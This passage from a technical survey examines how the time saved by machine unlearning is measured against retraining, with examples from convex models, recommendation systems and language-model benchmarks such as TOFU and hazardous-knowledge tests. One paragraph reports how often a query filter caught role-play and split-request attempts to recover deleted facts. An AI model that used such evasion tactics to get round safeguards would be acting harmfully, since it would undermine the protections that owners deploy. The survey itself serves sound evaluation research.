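The Dunnhumby experiment is a fair test of the speed target, but it can't show whether SCIF removed the fake accounts' influence, because those accounts evidently did little damage. SCIF's model scored exactly the same for recommendation quality as the original model, which had trained on the spam, and both scored higher than the retrained model.

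### When later deletions cost more than the first

The break-even formula assumes that every deletion takes equally long, which may not hold. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) classifies unlearning algorithms by how the time per update grows at a fixed level of accuracy. An algorithm is *strong* if that time stays constant or grows at most logarithmically with the number of updates. It is *weak* if the time may grow polynomially, for example in proportion to the number of updates or its square. Between the 10th update and the 1,000th, logarithmic growth triples the time per update, while quadratic growth multiplies it by 10,000.

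Even linear growth in the time per deletion makes the break-even point come much earlier. If the first deletion in the weekly example takes one hour, the second two hours and the third three, then six deletions take 21 hours and seven take 28. Total unlearning time therefore exceeds the 24-hour retraining time at the seventh request instead of the 25th. Ginart and colleagues developed an earlier deletion method for clustering, a technique that groups similar data points. Neel and colleagues classify that method as weak because its average time per update grows in this way.

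Their own method takes a few gradient steps from the previous model, then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model. For the simplest class of models, the number of steps stays constant if the owner keeps a secret copy without the noise and starts the next update from it. If the owner keeps only the noisy version, the number of steps grows logarithmically. However, anyone who obtained the secret copy might be able to learn something about the deleted data.

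The definition fixes the accuracy because a method could otherwise stay fast by letting the model get worse. Neel and colleagues treat growing error as equivalent to growing time. They therefore count one Newton-step method as weak, since its error rises in proportion to the number of deletions.

Their proofs cover only convex models, where every local minimum of the training error is also a global minimum. For neural networks, the evidence has to come from experiments that run many deletions in a row. Lubitzsch and colleagues did this on part of the RSC15 data, removing the same kind of spam in batches of different sizes. Recall here is the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20 recommendations.

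| Fake accounts per batch | SCIF: seconds per account | SCIF: recall | Kookmin: seconds per account | Kookmin: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.55 | 3.6% | 0.779 | 47.2% |
| 16 | 13.15 | 57.7% | 0.059 | 55.8% |
| 256 | 1.26 | 57.8% | 0.012 | 57.5% |

Removing accounts one at a time ruined SCIF's model and noticeably damaged Kookmin's. Larger batches were faster and did less damage. SCIF needed 58 minutes for 256 separate deletions but about five and a half minutes for one batch of 256. A spam team can wait for a full batch, but someone who has asked a service to stop recommending alcohol can't reasonably wait for 255 other people, which is why the sensitive-item scenario handles each user separately.

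The time saving measured on the first deletion can be misleading even if the hundredth takes as long as the first, because the model's accuracy may have fallen by then. Researchers who time a sequence of deletions should also report the model's accuracy after the last one.

### Deletions that need no update

Some methods reduce the average time per request by doing nothing for most requests. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* reports a test with 200 single-example deletions that included two existing methods that skip retraining when they can. A large share of these two methods' deletions took practically no time.

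In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) base their approach on this idea. Some learning algorithms depend on only a small part of their training data, called the core set. A support vector machine, for example, draws a boundary between two classes, and only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position. If the system stores only the model and the core set, deleting any other example requires no work.

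Lu and colleagues prove that the expected time per deletion is at most

(core-set deletions ÷ all deletions) × time per core-set deletion,

where both counts are the most that the model can absorb before its accuracy guarantee lapses. If 5% of deletions fall in the core set and each of those takes an hour, the average is three minutes. The 50 weekly requests would then take about two and a half hours in total, instead of 50. The average hides a split, though, because 95% of people would wait no time and the other 5% a full hour.

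Lu and colleagues calculate how this average depends on the amount of data and the number of features for their own algorithm, which trains a linear classifier. The average improves on ordinary exact unlearning only when the dataset is large relative to the number of features. With a million examples and constants ignored, the bound for one setting of the algorithm is about a seventh of the computation ordinary exact unlearning needs when there are 10 features, but it offers no improvement when there are 100.

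The saving also depends on a weaker definition of unlearning. Retraining might choose a different core set, because deleting one example can make another matter that didn't before. Lu and colleagues only require the system to look as if it had trained on what is left of the original core set. They argue that this is enough against an attacker who can see everything the system stores but not the rest of the training data. An owner who needs the result to match retraining can't use this shortcut, so anyone who uses the expected deletion time to calculate a relative time reduction should say that the target is different.

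Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. They estimate how much each training example influenced the model and drop the least influential ones before running an ordinary unlearning method. Dropping them from both the forget set and the retain set cut running time by up to about half, with similar results on accuracy and membership inference attacks. Halving the time per request doubles the number of requests that can be handled before a single retraining would be faster, though the time spent estimating influence reduces this gain. Calculating the second derivatives takes the most computation in that estimate, but it is done only once after training, and later requests can reuse the result.

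How much time either approach saves depends on who asks for deletion. Lu and colleagues' bound is weakest when requests come mainly from people whose data is unusual, because unusual examples are the most likely to be in the core set. A test that deletes examples at random would then underestimate the average time a deletion takes.

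## Large language models, where retraining is not run

For large language models, researchers usually do not measure the retraining time in the formula. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) call the retrained model a "theoretical ideal" because language models cost too much to retrain from scratch. Researchers instead estimate the retraining time, repeat only a short final stage of training, or leave retraining out and report the unlearning time in seconds. The same unlearning run can therefore show a time saving of 99.9999% or 56%, depending on the retraining baseline.

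### Estimating the cost from the number of tokens

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word, and an operation is one multiplication or addition. For each token, the model multiplies by every weight and adds the result, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

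The smallest of Meta's original Llama 3 models has roughly 8 billion weights and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or half a million hours on one H100 graphics card running at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second. An unlearning run over 16 million tokens takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 32 minutes on the same card.

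The number of weights cancels out, so unlearning takes 16 million ÷ 15 trillion, or about one millionth, of the compute of retraining. That is a relative time reduction of 99.9999%. The reduction would be 99.999% for a method that processes ten times as many tokens and 99.99999% for one that processes a tenth as many. The slower method takes a hundred times as long as the faster one, but their scores differ by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Nearly every unlearning method scores this well, including methods that don't make the model forget anything.

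The estimate is rough, but doubling or halving the compute used for pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) would change only the sixth digit of the percentage. The details of the estimate matter more when comparing unlearning methods with one another. NPO, for example, also runs a frozen copy of the original model on the forget set, which adds two operations per weight per token to the usual six.

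The estimate does help when a system receives many requests. If each unlearning run takes about one millionth of the computation of pretraining, about 940,000 separate runs would use as much computation as one new pretraining run, which could leave out all the unwanted data at once. Bae and colleagues expect real systems to receive thousands or even millions of requests, so the largest services could reach that number. They also suggest that periodic retraining could handle many of the requests.

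### Repeating only the fine-tuning

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes retraining practical by limiting it to the fine-tuning stage. The benchmark has 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data should contain nothing about them, so fine-tuning the original pretrained model on only the retained pairs gives a proper reference.

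With 10% of the authors removed, the forget set has 400 pairs and the retain set has 3,600. Many methods train on the forget pairs and an equal number of retained ones, or 800 pairs per epoch. If unlearning and retraining both run for five epochs, unlearning takes 22.2% of the retraining time, a reduction of 77.8%.

The original setting for fine-tuning is five epochs, which *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also uses. The number of unlearning epochs varies more. It is apparently five for gradient ascent in *SOUL* (2024), but ten in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) and *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026). Ten epochs of unlearning would reduce the saving to 55.6%.

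The table gives the saving for three kinds of method, assuming that all pairs are equally long and that retraining always takes five epochs.

| What the method processes | Saving, five epochs | Saving, ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Forget pairs only | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Forget pairs and as many retained pairs | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| The same, plus a frozen copy run on the forget pairs | 74.1% | 48.1% |

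These percentages are useful for comparing methods, and they are low enough that time spent on other steps, such as tuning, matters. At a 55.6% saving, a third tuning trial would make unlearning slower than retraining. If each pair has about 100 tokens, the same ten-epoch run covers 800,000 tokens and saves more than 99.9999% compared with pretraining. Anyone reporting a percentage for a language model therefore has to state which stage of training they would repeat.

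A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own records and later has to remove a customer's data can realistically repeat the fine-tuning without that data. If the data was never in the pretraining set, this removes its influence completely. Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't remove anything the model learned in pretraining, such as facts about public figures or hazardous biology.

TOFU remains one of the most widely used benchmarks for language models, according to Yang and colleagues. Like TOFU, MUSE, a benchmark for removing books and news articles, starts from a fine-tuned model (*OpenUnlearning*, 2025). A single retrained model can serve as the reference for many experiments on such benchmarks. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audits 398 released models, unlearned with eight methods, and TOFU supplies the model fine-tuned without the forget set. Whoever trains such a reference model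 could publish its training time along with its weights.

### Short retraining runs that nobody timed

Some papers leave out the retraining time even when retraining would probably take minutes. Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE*, call time efficiency critical, particularly in comparison with retraining, but report only unlearning times. Their method, OBLIVIATE, trains a model never to produce chosen words, while other parts of the training objective preserve its fluency and general knowledge. Removing 10% of the TOFU authors from a model with 7 billion weights took 457 seconds on one H100.

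Retraining that model for five epochs on 3,600 pairs of 100 tokens would need about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which takes about three minutes at 400 trillion operations per second. Short texts and small batches rarely allow that speed, so three minutes is optimistic. In Xu and colleagues' timings, random labelling took 159 seconds. If it made five passes over the 400 forget pairs, retraining at the same rate would take 24 minutes, and OBLIVIATE would have saved 68% of that time. If retraining took only three minutes, OBLIVIATE took more than twice as long. Only timing a retraining run could settle this, and it would probably have taken less than half an hour.

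The same question arises for GraphSU, the method in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026). GraphSU looks for training examples that would help someone reconstruct a deleted fact and weakens the model's memory of those too. On TOFU, updating GPT-2 Medium, a small model with about 355 million weights, took 5.7 to 6.9 minutes per request, including setup. Five epochs of retraining would take about ten seconds at the ideal rate. Even at a fortieth of that rate, retraining would take about as long as one update.

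GraphSU also takes 452 seconds to build a graph of related examples, which later requests can reuse. Its full audit, which tests for the deleted facts with thousands of prompts, takes another 63 to 83 minutes. If an owner had to pass that audit before releasing each model, checking the deletion would take roughly ten times as long as performing it.

### Seconds without a retraining time

Nobody can time the retraining run for knowledge acquired in pretraining, and a comparison in seconds depends on which other methods are included. Xu and colleagues report that OBLIVIATE took 992 seconds to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, while another method, ELM, took 82,422 seconds, or almost 23 hours. OBLIVIATE therefore took 98.8% less time than ELM. However, RMU, an older method that disturbs the model's internal representations of hazardous text, needed only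 120 seconds.

The table combines some of Xu and colleagues' running times with their results on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would score about 25%, so successful unlearning should bring the two hazardous-knowledge scores close to 25% and leave the general-knowledge score unchanged.

| Method | Time (s) | Biosecurity (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
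| Original model | | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 120 | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 511 | 24.7 | 26.9 | 23.0 |
| NPO | 786 | 63.5 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| OBLIVIATE | 992 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 56.1 |
| ELM | 82,422 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |

ELM and RMU scored within a point of each other on all three tests, but ELM took 689 times as long. Being faster than ELM is therefore weak evidence that a method is fast. OBLIVIATE has a relative time reduction of about −730% when compared with RMU.

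OBLIVIATE lowered the biosecurity score by 3.6 points more than RMU and the cybersecurity score by 3 points more, but it also lost 1.4 points more general knowledge. An extra 15 minutes is a short wait for someone who needs those lower hazard scores. The case for OBLIVIATE is stronger on Llama 3, where RMU left the biosecurity score at 49.4% and cut general knowledge from 62.1% to 40.1%, although Xu and colleagues give no running times for that model.

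RMU's poor result on Llama 3 could partly reflect its settings. Yüce and colleagues tuned nine methods under a common protocol and found that several older ones did much better than earlier papers had reported. RMU ranked third of the nine on TOFU, scoring 85.9 out of 100 on their combined measure of forgetting and retention, while their own new method scored 91.7.

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), Ye, Zhang and Wu also compare their method's running time only with those of other unlearning methods. Their method, ROCR, edits a single matrix of weights so that the model treats one concept as another. To make a Llama 3 model forget Stephen King, for example, it redirects his name to Donald Trump. One such edit took 21 seconds on an A100 graphics card. DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals over its original answers, took up to 40 minutes, so ROCR reduced the time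 by up to about 99.1%.

Ye and colleagues consider even this comparison "somewhat unfair to ROCR", because it leaves out building the text collections that the other methods train on. But the 21 seconds also appear to leave out some of ROCR's own preparation. To protect unrelated knowledge, ROCR first records how the model processes 100,000 Wikipedia entries. If the entries average 500 tokens, running the whole model on them would take about as many operations as the 16-million-token unlearning run above, though ROCR could stop at the layer it edits. The owner needs to make this recording only once per model.

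The edited model also behaves differently from a retrained one. When Ye and colleagues asked it for King's first novel, it named *The Art of the Deal*, Trump's business book. A model that had never read about King would not be especially likely to give that answer. ROCR may be a good way to stop a model from revealing facts, but its 21 seconds don't measure how quickly it can reproduce the result of retraining.

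### Methods that slow down every query

Some methods filter users' questions without changing the model's weights. CURaTE, from Bae and colleagues, trains a small separate model before deployment to judge whether two sentences are about the same thing. The system stores each deletion request in a database and refuses to answer any question that is close enough to a stored request.

Adding an entry is almost instant, but the system has to search the database for every question, including those unrelated to any deletion. The total time after Q queries is

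unlearning time + Q × added time per query.

Bae and colleagues measured both parts on a benchmark with ten rounds of requests, each covering three people. The totals below are calculated from their average time for one round of unlearning and the added time per query in the last round. GUARD also filters queries, but it trains a new classifier for each set of requests and uses a slow search to keep forgotten words out of its answers. O3 trains a small add-on to the model and decides for each query how strongly to apply it.

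| Method | Unlearning | Added per query | Total, 8 queries | Total, 1,000 queries | Total, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 195.6 s | 0 s | 195.6 s | 195.6 s | 195.6 s |
| GUARD | 2.8 s | 25.5 s | 206.8 s | 7.1 hours | 29.5 days |
| O3 | 327.6 s | 0.05 s | 328.0 s | 377.6 s | 1.5 hours |
| CURaTE | 0.04 s | 0.01 s | 0.12 s | 10 s | 16.7 minutes |

GUARD unlearns 98.6% faster than gradient ascent, but it adds time to each query and has used more time in total by the eighth. The break-even point is the unlearning time saved divided by the added time per query, which is 192.8 ÷ 25.5, or about 7.6 queries.

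CURaTE also has a break-even point, at about 19,600 queries per round of requests. The published delay of 0.01 seconds per query is rounded, so the true break-even point could be anywhere from 13,000 to 39,000 queries. A busy service would pass that within a day. Its users would certainly notice GUARD's delay of 25.5 seconds, but they would hardly notice CURaTE's.

GUARD's average probably depends on what people ask, because GUARD runs its slow search on the questions its classifier flags. Ordinary traffic might contain few questions about deleted facts, which would lower the average and postpone the break-even point. However, in Bae and colleagues' tests on three benchmarks, only about a third of the flagged questions concerned the forget set, so GUARD would also be slow to answer many harmless questions.

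The published times also omit the search for good settings and CURaTE's training before deployment. That training should be short, since the model has only 109 million weights and trains for one epoch.

CURaTE's search takes longer as deletions accumulate. Bae and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds per query with 200,000 entries. With a million entries, comparing a question with every entry took 623 milliseconds. An approximate search took 115 milliseconds but found only about 79% of the ten closest entries, so it might miss the entry that should trigger a refusal. At 115 milliseconds per query, CURaTE would lose its time advantage over a round of gradient ascent after about 1,700 queries.

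Gradient ascent is a poor standard for this comparison because it can ruin the model. After three rounds on TOFU, the model's answers to retained questions had almost nothing in common with the correct ones. UniErase, which also changes the weights, kept most of the retained knowledge and took 323 seconds per round on the timing benchmark. GUARD's total time would exceed 323 seconds at the 13th query.

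A filter doesn't protect against someone who obtains the model's weights, which still contain everything. It can also miss disguised questions. At one of its standard settings, CURaTE caught 78% of attempts that used role-play and 41% of those that split the request into pieces. An owner who only serves answers through a website might accept these weaknesses because deletion is almost instant, but one who publishes the weights can't use the method.

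### Choosing a useful reference

If the unwanted data entered only during fine-tuning, researchers should usually time a repeat of that fine-tuning. On a benchmark as small as TOFU, they have little reason to estimate the time instead.

For knowledge from pretraining, the most informative reference is the fastest existing method that produces an equally good model. An owner would actually use that method, whereas a half-million-hour retraining run is not an option. "Equally good" must be defined in advance, for example as hazardous-knowledge scores below 31% with at most two points of general knowledge lost. By that standard, RMU is the reference for Zephyr-7B, and OBLIVIATE is slower. A small change in the definition can leave no reference method. If the hazardous-knowledge limit were 28%, RMU would no longer qualify, and OBLIVIATE would miss the general-knowledge requirement by 0.4 points.

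A stated compute budget avoids this problem. Every method gets the same number of GPU-hours on the same type of card, including tuning and preparation, and researchers compare the best model from each. Giving every method the same number of tuning trials isn't quite equivalent, because a trial takes longer for a method that also runs a frozen copy of the model. The ranking may depend on the budget, since a method that needs careful tuning could lose with two GPU-hours and win with fifty. Reporting results for at least two budgets would help. For methods that filter queries, the budget also has to include an assumed number of queries, because GUARD would compare very well with none and very badly with a thousand.

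## How much time can be saved at equal quality: the theoretical limits

An unlearning method can nearly always save more time by stopping earlier and leaving a less accurate model. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, rule this out by comparing the two routes at the same accuracy. Their measure is the unlearning complexity ratio:

steps that unlearning needs to reach a target accuracy ÷ steps that retraining needs to reach it.

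Each step computes a gradient (the slope of the error) on one training example and updates the weights. If all steps take equally long, the ratio of unlearning steps to retraining steps is the fraction of retraining time that unlearning needs to reach equal quality. The unlearning method must also satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee, so that its output hardly depends on what was in the forget set.

Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the ratio for the best possible method on the hardest problem in a broad class. The bounds therefore describe what anyone can guarantee in advance, but a method may do much better on an easy problem.

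### The accuracy target and the privacy strength

The accuracy target, e, is the maximum allowed excess risk, which is the model's average error on retained data minus the lowest average error that any choice of weights could achieve. The largest excess risk that a model could have before training, with all its weights at zero, is e0. If e0 ÷ e = 100, training has to remove 99% of e0. Retraining needs a number of steps proportional to e0 ÷ e, so halving e doubles the work.

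The strength of the privacy guarantee is

κ = √(2 × ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε.

κ is the amount of random noise needed to hide the forget set's effect. At κ = 1, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation equal to the furthest the forget set could have moved the model. A stronger guarantee, with smaller ε and δ, requires a larger κ.

### What the proofs assume

The bounds depend on four main assumptions:

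- The loss (the error that training minimises) is strongly convex. Plotted against the weights, it forms a bowl that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, µ, in every direction, so it has a single lowest point. Its slope never exceeds a fixed limit, L.
- The original model is exactly at the lowest point for the full training data.
- The method is first-order, which means that it uses gradients but not curvature.
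- The method can't use the forget set.

Under these assumptions, the original model is at most r ÷ (1 − r) × L ÷ µ from the ideal retrained one. At the original model's minimum, the gradients from the forget set and the retain set cancel out. Because the forget set is only a fraction r of the data, the average gradient on the retain set is at most r ÷ (1 − r) × L. The loss has curvature of at least µ, so the distance to the retrained model is at most this gradient divided by µ.

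### Adding noise, then fine-tuning

Van Waerebeke and colleagues obtain their upper bound from a simple method adapted from the one by Neel and colleagues:

1. Add random noise to every weight, scaled by κ and the largest possible shift.
2. Train on the retain set, one example at a time, with smaller and smaller steps.
3. Return an average of the models along the way, giving more weight to later ones.

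The noise provides the guarantee, and the training can't weaken that guarantee because it uses only retained data. But the noise moves the model away from the ideal retrained model. With d weights, the expected squared distance between the two is at most (1 + dκ²) times the square of the largest possible shift. The 1 comes from the forget set and the dκ² from the noise.

The number of steps needed to cover that distance is proportional to its square and to (e0 ÷ e)². Dividing by retraining's steps gives a bound on the complexity ratio of order

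(r ÷ (1 − r))² × (1 + dκ²) × e0 ÷ e.

The bound scales with the square of the forget set's size, because the original model starts closer to the one unlearning should produce when the forget set is smaller. Fine-tuning for a fixed number of epochs does not benefit from this. The bound rises as the accuracy target becomes stricter, so starting from the original model saves relatively less time.

### Trivial, efficient and inefficient unlearning

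Van Waerebeke and colleagues divide the possible targets into three regimes. In the table, ρ stands for r ÷ (1 − r), and c is an unspecified constant.

| Regime | Condition | Complexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | e is at least ρ × (ρ + √d × κ) × e0 | 0, because adding noise is enough |
| Efficient | e is well above ρ² × (1 + dκ²) × e0 | Well below 1 |
| Inefficient | e is below c × ρ² × (1 + κ²) × e0 | At least some fixed positive number |

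To see why the inefficient regime exists, suppose two retain sets lead to different models, and each is paired with a forget set that cancels the difference. Training on either full dataset gives the same original model, so that model contains no information about which retain set was used. An unlearning method has to learn this from retained examples, just as retraining does.

Unlearning that is "inefficient" in the theorem's sense could still save a constant fraction of retraining time, perhaps even a large one. The theorem only prevents the ratio from shrinking towards zero, for instance as the forget set gets smaller. The best method also can't be much slower than retraining, because an owner can always discard the original model and retrain.

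### A worked example

Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data, the model has 100 weights, and κ is 1. If we take the unknown constant to be 1, the bound is (1 ÷ 99)² × 101 × e0 ÷ e, or about 0.0103 × e0 ÷ e. The step counts in the table are relative.

| e0 ÷ e | Retraining steps | Unlearning steps | Bound on the ratio | Time reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 50 | 50 | 25.8 | 0.52 | 48% |
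| 100 | 100 | 103 | 1.03 | None guaranteed |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,305 | 10.3 | None guaranteed |

The guaranteed saving disappears when e0 ÷ e reaches 97. With a forget set of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would last until the ratio reached about 9,900.

The inefficient regime begins at about 4,900, again ignoring constants. Between 97 and 4,900, neither bound shows whether a large saving is possible. This gap arises because the upper bound contains the number of weights and the lower bound doesn't. Van Waerebeke and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

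The constants in the proofs also affect the saving. The step limits are 64 × ρ² × (1 + dκ²) × (e0 ÷ e)² for unlearning and about 16 × e0 ÷ e for retraining. Their ratio is four times as large as in the table, so the saving at e0 ÷ e = 20 would be 18%, and the break-even point would be at an e0 ÷ e of about 24. The published condition for the trivial regime implies that noise alone is enough up to an e0 ÷ e of about 10. But its proof replaces L² ÷ µ with e0, which is only an eighth as large, and correcting this lowers the limit to about 1.2.

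The example also uses a weak privacy guarantee. With δ = 0.00001, κ = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.84, which allows some outcomes to be about 127 times more likely under one route than the other. Lowering ε to 1 raises κ to 4.84 and, if the constant is again 1, lowers the break-even point from 97 to about 4. At ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees no saving at any accuracy target.

### Tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits

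Van Waerebeke and colleagues also measured the ratio in experiments where 1% of the data was to be forgotten. They timed noise-and-fine-tune against retraining by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method that updates the weights from a few examples at a time. One experiment used a synthetic problem based on the hard cases in the proof, and the other trained a linear model on images of handwritten digits. They varied e and κ and averaged 50 runs for each combination.

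All three regimes appeared in both experiments, and the ratio was well below 1 over a large range of targets. On the synthetic problem, the permitted κ at the boundary of the trivial regime rose in proportion to e, as predicted. On the digits, it rose with the square root of e. The digit loss is smooth, so small amounts of noise near its minimum raise it only slightly.

The digit results somewhat overstate what an owner could achieve, because the researchers set the amount of noise using the actual distance between the original and retrained models, which an owner couldn't know without retraining.

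### A percentage needs a quality target

In the worked example, the same method on the same data has a relative time reduction of 79%, 48% or zero, depending on the accuracy required. The percentage is therefore undefined without a quality target. If a method has a privacy guarantee, the report should also give ε and δ, since they can move the break-even point as much as the accuracy requirement does.

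Unlearning and retraining also have to stop at the same target. If unlearning stopped at e0 ÷ e = 20 while retraining continued to 100, the calculated saving would be 96% instead of 79%, but only because the unlearned model would be worse.

### Methods that use the forget set

The limit for strict accuracy targets applies only to methods that ignore the forget set. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, get past it with a first-order method called VRU. At each step, VRU combines three gradients:

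- the current model's gradient on a retained example
- minus the original model's gradient on the same example
- minus ρ times the original model's gradient on a forget example.

The last two terms cancel on average because the two sets' gradients balance at the original model, so VRU's average step is in the right direction. While the current model is close to the original, the first two terms also nearly cancel for each example, so the steps are much less erratic than in ordinary fine-tuning. VRU adds its noise at the end, and needs less of it the longer it has trained.

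As a result, VRU's steps increase in proportion to e0 ÷ e, as retraining's do, and the bound on the ratio no longer depends on the accuracy target. Apart from constants and slowly growing terms, it is

ρ² × (condition number)³ × (1 + dκ² × ln(1 ÷ δ)).

The condition number is the loss's greatest curvature divided by its least, so the method also needs a loss whose curvature has an upper limit. In the worked example with δ = 0.00001, the bound guarantees a saving only if the condition number is below about 2. However, the bound describes the worst case, and VRU did well in practice. Van Waerebeke and colleagues tested several methods on handwritten digits, allowing each as many gradient calculations as ten epochs of retraining. VRU had the lowest excess risk at every unlearning ratio from 0.1% to 10%, and at 0.1% its excess risk was nearly 100 times lower than the next best method's.

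These results don't extend to every method that uses the forget set. Van Waerebeke and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues showing that simply alternating gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set can leave a model worse than the original.

### What second-order methods add

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, drop the restriction to gradients. Their method takes Newton steps, which also use the curvature of the loss. It then adds noise, shaped to fit the retained data instead of being equal in every direction. Their proofs cover linear models such as logistic regression, with a regulariser, an added penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. With the most common regulariser, the number of Newton steps is of order

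M × √(r × π ÷ µ) + log(r × π ÷ (µ × permitted distance)).

Here µ is the strength of the regulariser, and π measures how badly the original model fits the forget data. M is 0 for squared error and 1 for logistic regression. The permitted distance is how far the model, before noise is added, may be from the ideal retrained one.

The accuracy target and the privacy guarantee affect only the logarithm. Requiring the model to be 100 times closer adds about 4.6 to the second term. Under the noise-and-fine-tune bound, making the excess-risk target 100 times stricter multiplies the number of steps by 10,000. The two papers measure quality differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a strict target affects a Newton method much less.

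Doikov and Koloskova also prove that the content of the forget set matters as well as its size. If the retrained model would predict the forgotten examples well, the original model is already close to the retrained one. Forgetting ordinary records should therefore take less work than forgetting the same number of mislabelled ones.

However, the paper has no experiments and doesn't compare its number of steps with the number retraining needs. Each Newton step goes through the retained data and builds a d × d table of curvatures, where d is the number of weights. The table has 10,000 entries for a model with 100 weights, but about 125 trillion for an image classifier with 11.2 million. Retraining could also use Newton steps and benefit from the same logarithm.

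### Sharded training and deep networks

The 2025 lower bound implies that exact unlearning can't be asymptotically faster than retraining if it starts from a single, ordinarily trained model. SISA's speed-ups are consistent with this bound because SISA changes how the original model is trained.

Deep networks fall outside the theory because their losses aren't convex. Even if they were convex, the number of weights would be a problem. Van Waerebeke and colleagues estimate that, with d weights, n training examples and a realistic accuracy target, the ratio for forgetting one example at κ = 1 is about d ÷ n. For 100 weights and a million examples, that is 0.01%. For 11.2 million weights and 32,000 photographs, it is 350, so the formula wouldn't guarantee any saving, although unlearning may still be faster than retraining in deep networks.

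Some guarantees do cover deep networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) proves that a model can be made to forget data, whatever its loss function, by fine-tuning it with added noise and limits on the size of the weights and gradients. The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) tests this method on a small image classifier and reports that accuracy on the test set fell from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 more steps of fine-tuning didn't restore it.

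Dolgova and Stich argue that such a guarantee is too strong to allow both high accuracy and a time saving. The guarantee requires nearly the same distribution of results from any starting model, after a number of steps fixed in advance. If unlearning from the trained model misses its accuracy target 1% of the time, with ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the same procedure would miss it at most about 2.7% of the time from a randomly initialised model. Starting from random weights is retraining, so retraining would be just as fast. They call this a tension, not a strict impossibility, because tolerating the slightly higher failure rate could in principle make retraining much easier.

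One unlearning method requires similar results only from starting models as close together as the original and retrained models usually are, and adds noise to one block of weights at a time. Removing one class from CIFAR-10 took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46.37 for retraining, a relative time reduction of 98.2% if both times come from the same hardware. However, the unlearned model was less accurate, scoring 83.4% on the test set compared with 86.1% for the retrained model. Estimating the usual distance between the original and retrained models also took ten pairs of training runs, which would add more than 15 hours if each run took as long as retraining. An owner could reuse the estimate for similar deletions but would need a new one for a substantially different kind.

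## Reporting speed together with forgetting and utility

Khan used SCRUB to remove one class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. This took 241 seconds, compared with 1,142 for retraining, a relative time reduction of 79%. But the time saved is meaningless because the unlearned model classified only 13.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 80.4% for the retrained model and about 10% for random guessing.

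The usual checks for forgetting did not reveal the problem. SCRUB's model got none of the deleted class right, just like the retrained model. Its attack score of 50.1% was the closest to the ideal 50% of any model in the comparison, including the retrained one. The attack did little better than chance because the model was about equally bad on all images.

SCRUB's final test accuracy was between 12% and 14% in all four of Khan's class-removal experiments. When the forget set was a random 10% of the images instead, SCRUB took almost the same time (236 seconds) and reached 86.0% test accuracy, within one percentage point of retraining. The relative time reduction was 79% in both cases.

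Retraining on condensed data is a less extreme case. With one class removed, retraining on images merged by Blend saved 75.7% of the time, counting the time spent merging, but lowered test accuracy by 17.9 points. Pruning was faster and lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, so the time saved by using Blend does not justify the larger loss.

Researchers therefore need to report forgetting and utility alongside any time saving. They can list the three measures separately, set a limit or target for one of them, or combine them in a plot or score.

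### Separate columns

Reporting speed, forgetting and utility in separate columns leaves out the least information. The forgetting and utility columns should each give the signed difference from the retrained model. Accuracy on the forget set above the retrained model's suggests that the method removed too little of the forget set's influence, while accuracy far below it suggests that the method damaged the model or made the forget set easy to identify.

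Khan's tables instead use an arrow to mark lower forget accuracy as better. By that rule, Bad Distillation was the best method at forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, with a forget accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 87.5% for the retrained model. But its attack score was 82.9%, so an attacker could easily pick out the images it was meant to forget.

However, columns don't rank the methods. Readers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, and an author can emphasize whichever column looks best.

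### Time limits

A time limit removes speed from the comparison. Every method that finishes in time qualifies, and researchers then compare only forgetting and utility.

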